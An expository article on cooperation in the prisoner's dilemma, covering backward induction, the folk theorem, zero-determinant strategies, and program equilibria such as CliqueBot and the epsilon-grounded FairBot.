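# Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma between agents that can predict each other: proof, probability and their limits

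## The prisoner's dilemma and the version in which programs read each other

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation usually get the credit for discovering it. In early 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), they persuaded two colleagues to play a game of this kind a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker supplied the story of the prisoners, in which a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells. Each suspect can cooperate with the other by staying silent or defect by confessing. The prosecutor offers to free a suspect who confesses against a silent partner. If both confess, both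 go to prison with early parole, and if both stay silent, both get token sentences.

Since the 1980s, economists, computer scientists and logicians have studied a variant of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player hands the decision to a computer program, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. Stable cooperation is possible in this variant, even when the game is played only once. The extent to which this resolves the dilemma depends on how the variant changes the original game, so this section describes the original first.

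### Why defection wins in a single encounter

Call the players Row and Column. In each cell the first number is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 for cooperating and 3 for defecting. If Column defects, Row gets −1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. Defecting is one point better in both cases, so Row should defect. Game theorists say that defecting strictly dominates cooperating. The table is symmetric, so Column should defect too, and both get 0 when they could each have had 2 by cooperating.

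The argument holds even if Row does not know Column's payoffs or believe that Column is rational. Row need not be selfish either, because the payoffs can stand for anything Row cares about. Only their order matters: 3 for defecting alone, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating alone.

A second argument for the same answer uses the Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by switching while the other's choice stays the same. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could raise their payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting. If only one player cooperates, that player could raise their payoff from −1 to 0 by defecting. Switching from mutual defection lowers a player's payoff from 0 to −1, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, adds a third argument,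 that a cautious player would defect because, in the table above, defecting guarantees at least 0 while cooperating risks −1.

Philosophers have often tried to refute this reasoning, for instance by arguing that two similar reasoners will choose alike and should therefore cooperate. The game theorist Ken Binmore, in *Immanuel Kant and my mother*, calls the standard analysis trivial and the attempted refutations fallacious. Howard reports that Binmore also suggested studying players who each wear on their forehead a number that encodes their program. One can accept the dominance argument and still ask what happens when players can read each other's programs.

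### One encounter, many encounters, and programs

The familiar way to change the problem is to repeat the game. If the same two players meet repeatedly, a strategy is a rule that specifies a move for every possible history, and defecting in one round can lead the other player to stop cooperating in later rounds. This threat is absent when the game is played only once.

In the program game, each player writes and submits a program. Each program receives the other's source code as input and returns one action, cooperate or defect, and the players collect their payoffs from the table above. The players meet only once. Howard compared this to a tournament of masked players who can never recognise an individual but can see how an opponent thinks. Knowledge of the opponent's code replaces the memory of past conduct that players rely on in repeated play.

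The notation p(q) means the action that program p returns after reading program q. If Row submits p and Column submits q, the outcome is the pair (p(q), q(p)). This is defined only if every program returns an action. Howard ensured this with a time limit. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) also allows treating a program that never halts as defecting.

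The two simplest programs ignore their input. CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects. The new game's payoff table has a row and a column for every program that a player could submit, and the four cells for these two programs reproduce the original game's table.

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) distinguishes the game between agents, who choose actions, from a higher game between their designers, who choose agents. The dominance argument applies to the lower game, since it compares Row's two actions while holding Column's action fixed. A designer has to hold Column's *program* fixed instead, and the action that program returns may depend on which program Row submits. For example, CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so against it DefectBot earns 0 and another CliqueBot earns 2. DefectBot is therefore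 not a dominant choice for a designer.

So the program game is a new game with different choices, and cooperation in it does not refute the dominance argument in the old one. The new game adds equilibria, but mutual defection is still one of them. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove that every Nash equilibrium in plain actions remains an equilibrium when each player instead submits a constant program, one that always plays the same action. In the prisoner's dilemma, if Column has submitted DefectBot, any program of Row's earns 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating, so Row can do no better than to submit DefectBot too.

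The program game also makes the strong assumption that the code a program reads is the code that then runs. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on the dilemma raises the question of why a player should expect an opponent to carry out a visible intention if the opponent would gain by ignoring it. This is a serious worry between people, but the rules of the program game remove it, because players commit themselves when they submit their programs and a computer runs what they submitted. If a player could swap in DefectBot after the opponent had read a friendlier program, the players would be back in the original dilemma.

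Whether real agents are ever in this position is an empirical question. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) observes that traditional concepts such as Nash equilibrium were developed without mutual transparency in mind, so they may be less relevant to AI agents whose source code other agents can read. Transparency here means how much a program learns about its opponent's program before it acts, and it is complete in the program game defined so far. Duclaux and colleagues count model weights, company bylaws and constitutions as "programs" in the relevant sense, though few of these can be inspected perfectly.

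### Stable, unexploitable and robust

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, gave the new game its central concept. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player would gain by submitting a different one. Formally, if U(p, q) is Row's payoff when Row submits p and Column submits q, then Row's half of the condition is

U(p, q) ≥ U(p′, q) for every program p′,

and Column's half is the same with the roles exchanged. This is simply a Nash equilibrium among programs.

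The other two definitions come from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014). A program is unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. In the payoffs used here, this means it never receives −1. CooperateBot is exploitable, because DefectBot defects against it and receives 3. DefectBot is unexploitable because it never cooperates with anyone, so the property is worth little on its own.

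If two programs that make no random choices cooperate with each other, they are in equilibrium exactly when neither is exploitable. Each player gets 2 and can do better only by switching to a program that earns 3, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator. Such a program exists exactly when the opponent's program is exploitable. With random choices, a cooperating pair can be in equilibrium even if its programs are exploitable. A program that cooperates unconditionally on a small fraction of occasions can be exploited on those occasions, but the gain may be too small to make switching worthwhile.

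Cooperation is robust if it does not depend on the two programs being written identically. Howard saw the need for this early. If a program cooperates only with its own copies, adding a few spaces to it and changing its stored text to match produces a second program that behaves the same way and defects against the first. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to an all-out war between incompatible cliques.

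### How a program can refer to itself

A program needs access to its own source code if it compares its opponent with itself or asks how its opponent would respond *to it*. The source code can't include a verbatim copy of itself, since that copy would have to contain a further copy, and so on. Oesterheld avoids this problem by giving every program its own code as an extra input. This is only a convenience, because a program can reconstruct its own code without help. Programmers call a program that does so a quine.

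In Howard's plain-English version, the program consists of a set of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. To recover its whole text, the program writes out the quoted passage twice, first without the quotation marks and then with them. The quoted passage doesn't have to contain itself, because it contains only the first part of the program. Howard's BASIC version has 37 lines: eighteen instructions, the same eighteen stored as data, and a closing END. It reads another program line by line, checks the first half against the stored text and the second half against the same text with the word DATA in front, and prints either "Same Program" or "Different Program".

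Tennenholtz traces the underlying idea to John von Neumann, who described a computer program as both a set of instructions that a machine can carry out and a file that it can read.

### Proving what another program will do

Two programs can behave identically even if their source code is very different, so comparing code is a crude way to judge an opponent. A program could instead try to *prove* something about what its opponent will do.

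A formal system consists of axioms, which are its starting statements, and rules of inference for deriving further statements from them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains, a mechanical procedure can decide whether a statement is an axiom and whether a step follows the rules. A computer can therefore check any proposed proof line by line. Finding a proof is harder, but in principle a program can do it by brute force. The programs that Critch and colleagues define go through every string of characters up to some length, in alphabetical order, and check whether each one proves a given statement.

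The usual system in this field is Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Its axioms cover counting upward, addition, multiplication and induction. Induction is the principle that if a property holds for 0, and holds for n + 1 whenever it holds for n, then it holds for every whole number.

Arithmetic can express claims about programs because programs can be coded as numbers. Once each symbol is assigned a number, a little number theory packs any sequence of symbols into a single number. A program's source code therefore has a number. So does the record of a run, which is a sequence of machine states, each following from the one before by a fixed rule. The claim "p cooperates after reading q" becomes the claim that some number encodes a run of p on input q ending in "cooperate". PA can prove or fail to prove this like any other statement of arithmetic. For example,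 to prove that DefectBot defects against a particular program, it is enough to prove that DefectBot returns "defect" on every input. Even this proof needs a certain length, and Critch and colleagues point out that ten characters are too few and a billion are plenty.

Coding also brings self-reference into arithmetic, through a result that logicians call the diagonalisation lemma. For any property A of numbers that the system can express, one can construct a sentence D such that the system proves

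D ↔ A(the code number of D).

People often describe this as a sentence that "says of itself" that it has the property A. According to the encyclopedia entry, this description suggests too much, since the lemma guarantees only that the two sides of the equivalence are true or false together. That guarantee is enough for a program that bases its action on proofs about itself and its opponent.

A formal system is sound if every statement it proves is true. The program called FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. If the system it uses is sound, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, so it is unexploitable. This argument does not show whether FairBot ever finds such a proof when its opponent also requires one before cooperating.

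The programs cannot fully check the assumption of soundness. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system with enough arithmetic in it cannot prove even its own consistency. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Confidence in PA therefore has to come from outside PA, and nearly all mathematicians have that confidence.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* uses □x to mean that the statement x is provable in a chosen system, here PA. With a subscript, □ₖx means that x has a proof of length at most k. Proofs have code numbers too, so □x is itself the arithmetical statement that some number encodes a proof of x. If x is "Column's program cooperates", then □x means "PA proves that Column's program cooperates". The statement □x → x, "if x is provable then x", expresses soundness for the single statement x. PA can reason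 about x, □x and □x → x.

### What would count as an escape

Two players can cooperate by both submitting CooperateBot, but either would then gain a point by switching to DefectBot. A good solution must therefore be *stable*, so that neither player gains by changing programs. It must also be *safe*, so that a player who prepares for cooperation does not end up with −1 against an opponent who did not. Finally, it must be *robust*, so that cooperation does not require identical programs, because two designers working separately will almost never write the same program character for character.

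The players also have to reach the cooperative outcome. If each adopts the rule "do whatever the other does", mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with the rules. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, nothing in the two rules determines which will happen, so showing that cooperation is possible does not show that it occurs. The same problem arises for the programs' designers. Two DefectBots are still in equilibrium, so a proof that a cooperative equilibrium exists does not show that anyone will arrive at it. Duclaux and colleagues therefore distinguish the cooperation that an equilibrium can sustain from the cooperation that emerges under replicator dynamics, a model in which a strategy's share of a population grows when it earns more than the average.

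Theorems can establish whether a pair of programs is stable and safe, how far their cooperation survives differences in code, and what the two programs output when they play each other. They are less useful for predicting which programs people would submit or which would spread. Evidence on those questions comes from tournaments, simulated populations and experiments in which language models play the game. Whether any of these findings apply to AI agents in real use depends partly on how much the agents can learn about each other's code and whether the code they see is the code that runs.

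## What is proved about repeated play

Repeated play is the older way to get cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, and it requires no access to anyone's code. The threat of later defections can deter a player from defecting now, but how well it works depends heavily on whether the players know which round will be their last.

### Ten known rounds

Suppose both players know that they will play exactly ten rounds, and each wants the highest total. In round ten there is no later round to influence, so the dominance argument applies and both defect. In round nine, both know that they will defect in round ten whatever happens now, so nothing they do can bring a later reward or punishment, and they defect again. The same step applies to round eight, and so on back to round one. Both players finish with 0, although cooperating throughout would have given each of them 20. Game theorists call this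 argument backward induction.

The same result follows without reasoning backwards. According to *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, every Nash equilibrium of the finitely repeated game leads to defection in every round. If two strategies produce some cooperation, there is a last round in which a player cooperates. That player could instead defect in that round and every later one. The switch gains a point immediately and loses nothing afterwards, because the later rounds already gave the player 0 and a constant defector never receives less than that. The original pair was therefore not an equilibrium.

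Backward induction needs strong assumptions about what the players know. In round ten, Row only has to know the payoffs. In round nine, Row has to know that Column is rational and will therefore defect in round ten. In round eight, Row has to know that Column knows that Row is rational. Each earlier round adds another layer of knowledge, which makes nine layers by round one. The usual assumption is *common knowledge* of rationality, which means that everyone is rational, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) presents Robert Aumann's theorem that, in a natural class of games where players move one at a time, common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward-induction outcome. The theorem does not directly cover the repeated dilemma, where players move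 simultaneously, but the reasoning is similar.

A well-known objection to backward induction concerns what Row should conclude if Column cooperates in round one, which the argument rules out. *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2013) treats this question as a critical point against backward induction. The argument requires Row to keep expecting defection even after eight rounds of mutual cooperation, an assumption the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls even less realistic than common knowledge. But if Row would start to doubt Column's rationality, Column might benefit from cooperating early to create that doubt, so the assumption that both players are rational seems to recommend acting as if one were irrational.

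Natural selection can lead to mutual defection without any of this reasoning. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, simulated evolving populations that played the finite game. Defectors eventually exploited cooperators and eliminated cooperation, but partial cooperation could flourish for long periods before that.

### No known last round

Now suppose that after each round the players meet again with probability d, so there is no known last round to reason back from. Let both players use grim trigger, a strategy of cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting forever.

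If Row keeps cooperating, Row's expected total is

2 + 2d + 2d² + … = 2/(1 − d).

If Row defects now, Row gets 3 in this round and at most 0 in every later round, because Column will never cooperate again. Cooperating is at least as good if

2/(1 − d) ≥ 3, that is, d ≥ 1/3.

At d = 1/3 the expected length of the game is one and a half rounds, so with these payoffs cooperation does not require a long game. The threat is credible because a player who expects the other to defect forever does best by defecting forever too. The same formula applies if the game never ends but each player values the next round at d times the present one.

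Tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the opponent's previous move, is in equilibrium with itself under the same condition, but its threat is less credible. Suppose Column defects once and then returns to tit-for-tat. If Row retaliates, the two take turns defecting, and Row's payoffs are 3, −1, 3, −1 and so on. If Row overlooks the defection, Row gets 2 in every round. Overlooking it is better whenever d is above 1/3, so a rational player would not want to retaliate as tit-for-tat requires.

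Because the probability d is constant, no number of rounds is certain to be enough to reach the end. Real relationships do have upper limits, and the encyclopedia describes Kavka and Carroll's argument that backward induction applies again if the players have common knowledge of any such limit. A shopkeeper and a customer can be sure that they will not trade a trillion times. But to start the induction, they would also need to agree on the round at which the future stops mattering, and it is hard to believe that anyone has calculated this, let alone that both know the other has.

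### The folk theorem

Grim trigger can enforce many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. The general result is called the folk theorem. Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* states it for the infinitely repeated game in which players care about their average payoff per round. A pair of average payoffs is an equilibrium outcome exactly when it is feasible and gives each player at least the amount that the other cannot prevent them from getting. A pair is feasible if it is a weighted average of the four cells in the payoff table. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can always secure at least 0 by defecting, and the opponent can hold them to 0 by defecting too. So every feasible pair with no negative payoff is an equilibrium outcome.

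These outcomes include mutual cooperation, at 2 each, and mutual defection, at 0 each, but also some very unequal ones. Suppose that Column cooperates in every round while Row defects twice and cooperates once, over and over. Row averages (3 + 3 + 2)/3 = 8/3, and Column averages (−1 − 1 + 2)/3 = 0. If both players threaten to defect forever after any departure from this pattern, neither gains by departing, even though Column always cooperates and averages no more than it would under mutual defection.

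The theorem therefore shows that rational players need not defect, but it does not prove that they will cooperate. Nor does it show which of the many equilibria two players should choose. Much of this theory also applies to programs that simulate each other, and their games also have many equilibria.

### A small chance that the other player reciprocates

Cooperation is possible even when the last round is known, if the players are slightly unsure about each other. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) supposed that Column assigns a small probability q to Row being able to play only tit-for-tat. Otherwise Row is an ordinary rational player. They looked for sequential equilibria, in which each player's plan is best from every point onward, given beliefs updated on the play so far.

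If a rational Row defects after Column has cooperated, Column learns that Row is rational, because a tit-for-tat player would never do that. By backward induction, both then defect in every remaining round. Row therefore gains at most 3 from defecting first.

Row's alternative is to keep imitating tit-for-tat. With n rounds left, Column can cooperate until Row first defects and then defect for good. With this strategy, Column earns 2n if Row really is a tit-for-tat player and loses at most 1 otherwise. Column's expected total is therefore at least about 2qn − 1, which grows with n. If Row imitates tit-for-tat, Row's total is always within 4 points of Column's, because Row can suffer at most one more unanswered defection than Row inflicts. So Row's expected total also grows with n. When n is large enough, it exceeds 3, so a rational Row imitates tit-for-tat.

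With the payoffs used here, the bound of Kreps and colleagues implies that neither player defects while more than 5/q + 3 rounds remain, provided that no other equilibrium is better for both players. If Column thinks there is one chance in ten that Row is a reciprocator (q = 0.1), the bound is 53 rounds, so in a game of 1,000 rounds the players would cooperate in at least the first 947. With one chance in a hundred, it is 503 rounds, so they would cooperate for roughly the first half. At either probability, the bound does not rule out defection in any round of a ten-round game. But the bound is loose. At q = 1 it still allows defection in the last eight rounds, although Column would defect only in the last.

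This result is in one respect stronger than the folk theorem. In *every* sequential equilibrium of this model, the number of rounds with any defection stays below a limit that depends on q but not on the length of the game, so constant defection is no longer an equilibrium once the game is long enough.

Cooperation can arise even when Column knows that Row is an ordinary rational player, if Row is not sure that Column knows this. Row then plays tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving Column, and Column pretends to be deceived because doing so gives a higher payoff. This is possible because Row's rationality is not common knowledge. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is also enough to make cooperation possible.

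However, this result depends heavily on Column suspecting tit-for-tat in particular. Kreps and colleagues also considered players who suspect that the other might enjoy mutual cooperation. If only one player is under suspicion, both defect throughout. If both are, some equilibria have long cooperation and others do not. According to the encyclopedia, with other kinds of doubt, equilibria can have any level of cooperation. There is some evidence that tit-for-tat is a reasonable assumption for people. Andreoni and Miller tested the model in the laboratory in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and reported that it appeared to predict behaviour well.

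### Players with limited memory

The other approach keeps the players fully informed but limits the complexity of their strategies. Without that limit, strategies can be extremely complex. Neyman notes that writing down the number of possible strategies in a hundred-round prisoner's dilemma would take more digits than there are letters in all the world's books.

The standard model of a limited player is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies a move, and the opponent's move determines which state comes next. Tit-for-tat needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting.

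If both players use tit-for-tat in the ten-round game, each gets 20. Row could get 21 by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth, but a machine with nine states cannot count to ten. If it cooperates for nine rounds against a cooperating opponent, it must be back in one of its earlier states by round ten, so it cooperates again. Defecting sooner loses more than it gains. Tit-for-tat is therefore in equilibrium with itself when each machine has between two and nine states.

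Ten states are not many, so this result alone would be of little interest. Neyman's original paper, *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), allows much larger machines. For any whole number k, if the number of rounds T is large enough and each machine has between T^(1/k) and T^k states, there is an equilibrium in which the average payoff is within 1/k of the payoff for mutual cooperation. With k = 10, each player averages at least 1.9 in that equilibrium, even though a machine may have far more states than there are rounds.

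Machines of that size can easily count to T, so something else has to fill their memory. The University of Illinois' *Rationality and Complexity* outlines Papadimitriou and Yannakakis's method for doing this. Each player opens with a random string of moves, and some rounds follow to even out the scores. The players then alternate between cooperating for a while and proving that they remember both strings by playing back a combination of the two. If either makes a mistake, the other defects for the rest of the game. A machine that set aside enough states to count down to the last round would no longer have enough to remember the strings.

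According to *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, only one of the two machines has to be limited in this way, and its size can grow at any rate slower than exponential in the number of rounds. Neyman shows that above an exponential limit, the equilibrium payoffs are the same as for unlimited players, and both players defect throughout.

The cooperation in this construction looks fragile. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* objects that it works by using up the machine's capacity with a pattern so complicated that any noise would break it. The construction also brings back the problem of too many equilibria, because under Neyman's conditions the equilibrium payoffs of the finite game approach the whole range that the folk theorem allows.

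A simpler relaxation is to let players ignore small gains. In a ten-round game between two grim-trigger players, defecting in the last round adds one point to a total of 20, or a tenth of a point per round. Players who ignore gains that small have no reason to defect. The encyclopedia remarks that it may seem unfortunate for cooperation to depend on players lacking knowledge or ability, rather than on their having some additional capacity.

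### Strategies that control the other player's score

In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012), Press and Dyson showed that one player in a long repeated game can force a fixed linear relation between the two players' long-run average payoffs, whatever the opponent does. For three decades most researchers had assumed that neither player could have this kind of control. The strategies that achieve it are called *zero-determinant* strategies. Each consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

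Here are three that Row could use, worked out for the payoffs in this game:

| Outcome of the previous round | Score-setting | Extortionate | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 0.75 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Only Row cooperated | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Only Row defected | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Both defected | 0.25 | 0 | 0.2 |
| **Relation that Row enforces** | Column averages 1 | Row's average is twice Column's | Row falls twice as far short of 2 as Column |

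The extortionate case shows how this works. Let v₁, v₂, v₃ and v₄ be the long-run shares of the four outcomes, in the order of the table. Row cooperates in a share v₁ + v₂ of rounds. The strategy's own probabilities give that share as 0.8v₁ + 0.3v₂ + 0.5v₃. Over a long game the two must be equal, so

−0.2v₁ − 0.7v₂ + 0.5v₃ = 0.

Row's average payoff is 2v₁ − v₂ + 3v₃ and Column's is 2v₁ + 3v₂ − v₃. Subtracting twice Column's average from Row's gives −2v₁ − 7v₂ + 5v₃. This is ten times the left-hand side above, so it equals 0 whatever strategy Column uses.

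Column still controls the total payoff the two players share. If Column always defects, both get 0. If Column always cooperates, it gets 8/7 (about 1.14), the most it can get, while Row gets 16/7 (about 2.29), more than it would get from mutual cooperation. An opponent who adjusts step by step towards a higher score will end up cooperating fully on these unequal terms. *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting* (2026) concludes that such cooperation comes from the opponent's learning, not from rationality, and that the problem is now how to control other agents. An opponent who understands the situation can refuse these terms, as a player can refuse a take-it-or-leave-it offer in a bargaining game.

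Extortion does badly once it becomes common. If two players each force their own average to be twice the other's, both averages must be 0. Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, found a similar weakness in score-setting strategies. Their payoffs were 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone. They matched a strategy that holds every opponent's average to 2 against Pavlov, which repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. The score-setting strategy won every direct contest, by about 2.45 to 2. But it also held its own copies to 2, while Pavlov players earned 3 from each other. Pavlov drove it to extinction from every starting share of the population they tried.

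Adami and Hintze then let the score-setters recognise one another by a tag and cooperate among themselves. Score-setters that started with more than 20 percent of the population now took over from constant defectors. Adami and Hintze expected the advantage to be short-lived, because opponents would evolve to counteract the recognition. CliqueBot also depends on recognition, but it compares whole programs, which are harder to fake than a tag.

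*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) concludes that extortion cannot be the outcome of evolution but can help cooperation to emerge, and *Evolution of extortion in structured populations* (2014) likens it to a Trojan horse in spatial games. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that, in all but the smallest populations, generous zero-determinant strategies resist replacement by other strategies and can replace any non-cooperative zero-determinant strategy. Two players using the generous strategy in the table get 2 each, and a player using it against a less cooperative opponent accepts the larger share of the loss.

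Generous strategies give up some safety, but strategies with a longer memory may not need to. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* reports a supercomputer search of strategies that remember three rounds. A tiny fraction were "friendly rivals", which cooperate with each other and never let an opponent finish ahead. One of them, CAPRI, resisted replacement at every population size.

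Experiments with human opponents have given mixed results. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) found that extortioners outscored each of their human opponents but earned less than generous players, because people held back cooperation even though this reduced their own earnings. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, the games were longer and people knew that they faced a computer, and extortion earned more than generosity. People may resent an unfair person more than an unfair machine, but the longer games also gave them more time to learn that resisting did not earn them more.

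### Mistakes

Tit-for-tat depends on players carrying out and perceiving moves correctly. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and Row defects by accident. Column retaliates in the next round, while Row copies Column's earlier cooperation. They then take turns defecting until another mistake occurs, which may restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. In the long run all four outcomes become equally common, and each player averages (2 + 0 − 1 + 3)/4 = 1 per round. According to the encyclopedia, this holds for any error rate above zero and below one half. Rarer mistakes only delay the decline, so in a long enough game even a tiny error rate halves the average payoff from 2 to 1.

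The usual remedy is to forgive some defections. A formula by Molander gives the highest rate of forgiveness at which constant defection earns no more than mutual cooperation. For these payoffs the rate is two thirds. A constant defector then meets cooperation two thirds of the time and averages 2, the same as under mutual cooperation. The forgiving player averages −2/3 against that defector, so the forgiveness that protects it against accidents also leaves it open to exploitation.

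Two Pavlov players recover differently from an accidental defection. Both defect in the next round, find the result bad, and return to cooperation. But against a constant defector, Pavlov alternates between cooperating and defecting, and its payoff averages −1/2. When mistakes are so frequent that moves are nearly random, forgiveness no longer helps, and constant defection is the best reply.

### The single encounter and the last round

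A single encounter is the case d = 0. Cooperating then yields 2/(1 − 0) = 2 and defecting yields 3, so the inequality that supported cooperation fails. Doubt about the other player's type does not change this. In the model of Kreps and colleagues, a rational player defects in the last round even when sure that the other player reciprocates, because the other player will have no chance to respond. A limited automaton may cooperate in the last round, but only because it cannot detect that the round is the last. If it could, it would gain a point by defecting.

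In repeated play, the only reasons to cooperate come from later rounds. If there are no later rounds, any reason to cooperate has to come from the present round, as it can when programs read each other's code.

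## Equilibria of programs that compare or simulate each other

The simplest program that gives its opponent a reason to cooperate in a single encounter is CliqueBot:

```
CliqueBot(opponent):
    if opponent's code = my code:
        return Cooperate
    return Defect
```

Two copies of CliqueBot have the same code, so they cooperate and each player gets 2. If Row submits a program with different code, Column's CliqueBot defects, whatever the new program does. Row then gets 0 if the new program defects and −1 if it cooperates. Both payoffs are less than 2, and the same holds for Column, so the two copies are in equilibrium.

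The economist Preston McAfee described this program in 1984 and Howard in 1988. Oesterheld writes that Ariel Rubinstein (in a 1998 book) and Tennenholtz later used the same program. Barasz and colleagues named it CliqueBot.

CliqueBot resembles the old argument that two similar reasoners should cooperate because they will choose alike, but it does not depend on that argument. The program follows a hard-coded rule and computes nothing about payoffs, as the host remarks in the podcast interview *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), so only its designer has to compare them.

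### Identical down to the last character

In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld gives the example of one designer who writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and another who writes "if the programs are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". The two designers had the same idea, but their texts differ, so both programs defect and both players get 0. A single extra space has the same effect. Players who submit CliqueBot can lose the gains from cooperation in this way, but they can't be exploited.

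Designers who can talk beforehand can agree to use the same source code. This is harder if they work independently, perhaps years apart, on programs that do much more than play one prisoner's dilemma. CliqueBot could also include a list of other programs to cooperate with, but Barasz and colleagues object that somebody then has to decide in advance which programs belong on the list. Nakayama took a more systematic approach in *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma*, proving that a "kinship-recognizing" program can cooperate with sufficiently similar programs as well as with its own copies.

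### Which outcomes are possible

In the payoff table used here, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. If Row cooperates with probability x and Column, independently, with probability y, then Row's expected payoff is 3y − x and Column's is 3x − y.

Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for program games that closely resembles the one for repeated play. A pair of average payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium exactly when the players can produce it by randomising independently and each player gets at least the amount they can guarantee themselves, which is 0 in the prisoner's dilemma. The theorem covers only programs that are sure to halt.

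The construction extends CliqueBot. Both players submit the same text, which gives one probability of cooperating for Row and another for Column. Each program cooperates with the probability given for its side if the opponent's text matches its own, and defects otherwise. If a player submits anything else, the opponent defects and the player gets at most 0. So when the shared text gives both players at least 0, neither gains by switching to a different one.

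For example, the text could have Row cooperate with probability 1/3 and Column always cooperate. Row then averages 3 − 1/3 = 8/3 and Column averages 1 − 1 = 0. The threat of permanent defection can enforce the same lopsided division in repeated play. The theorem excludes only outcomes that leave someone below 0, as when Row always defects and Column always cooperates.

In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) reached a similar conclusion about conditional commitments in general. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, a working-paper version, mentions legal contracts, which each party honours on condition that the other does. It also mentions sellers' promises to match competitors' prices, which can keep every seller at the monopoly price.

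Such commitments can be circular. If each player commits to copying the other, the outcome is undetermined, and if one commits to copying while the other commits to doing the opposite, no outcome satisfies both commitments. Kalai and colleagues constructed a single commitment game that avoids these circularities. Its equilibria produce every feasible payoff pair that gives each player at least their guaranteed amount. Each player can still choose to play the original game without committing to anything.

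Like the folk theorem for repeated play, these theorems do not determine which equilibrium the players will reach, so a conflict over actions can become a conflict over which program to submit. Suppose Row submits a text under which Row cooperates 60 percent of the time and Column always cooperates, which gives Row an average payoff of 2.4 and Column 0.8. Column submits the same text with the roles reversed. If both players submitted either one of these texts, each would get at least 0.8. Because their texts differ, both programs defect and both players get 0.

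Oesterheld expressed "very mixed feelings" to Filan about folk theorems, which game theorists often regard as good news. The many possible equilibria include many that are barely better than the worst punishment the other players could inflict. Filan added that the more equilibria there are, the less likely the players are to coordinate on one. Oesterheld thought that programs with less information about each other might have fewer equilibria, and perhaps better ones.

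### Running the opponent's program

A program more robust than CliqueBot would respond only to what its opponent does, not to how the opponent's code is written. In the interview, Oesterheld said that "robust program equilibrium", unlike Nash equilibrium, is not a formally defined solution concept.

The obvious way to learn what an opponent does is to run it. A program that runs its opponent on its own code and copies the result cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot, regardless of the spacing in their code. It would also work well if Row had to submit a program first and Column could read it before choosing, because Column would then do best by submitting a program that cooperates.

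Two such programs, however, never halt. Row's program has to run Column's, which has to run Row's again, and each call waits forever for the next one to return. If the rules count a program that never halts as defecting, both players get 0.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, repaired this with a small random chance of stopping. The repaired program is called the epsilon-grounded FairBot, where epsilon (ε) is the chance:

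```
Epsilon-grounded FairBot(opponent):
    with probability ε:
        return Cooperate
    otherwise:
        return opponent(Epsilon-grounded FairBot)
```

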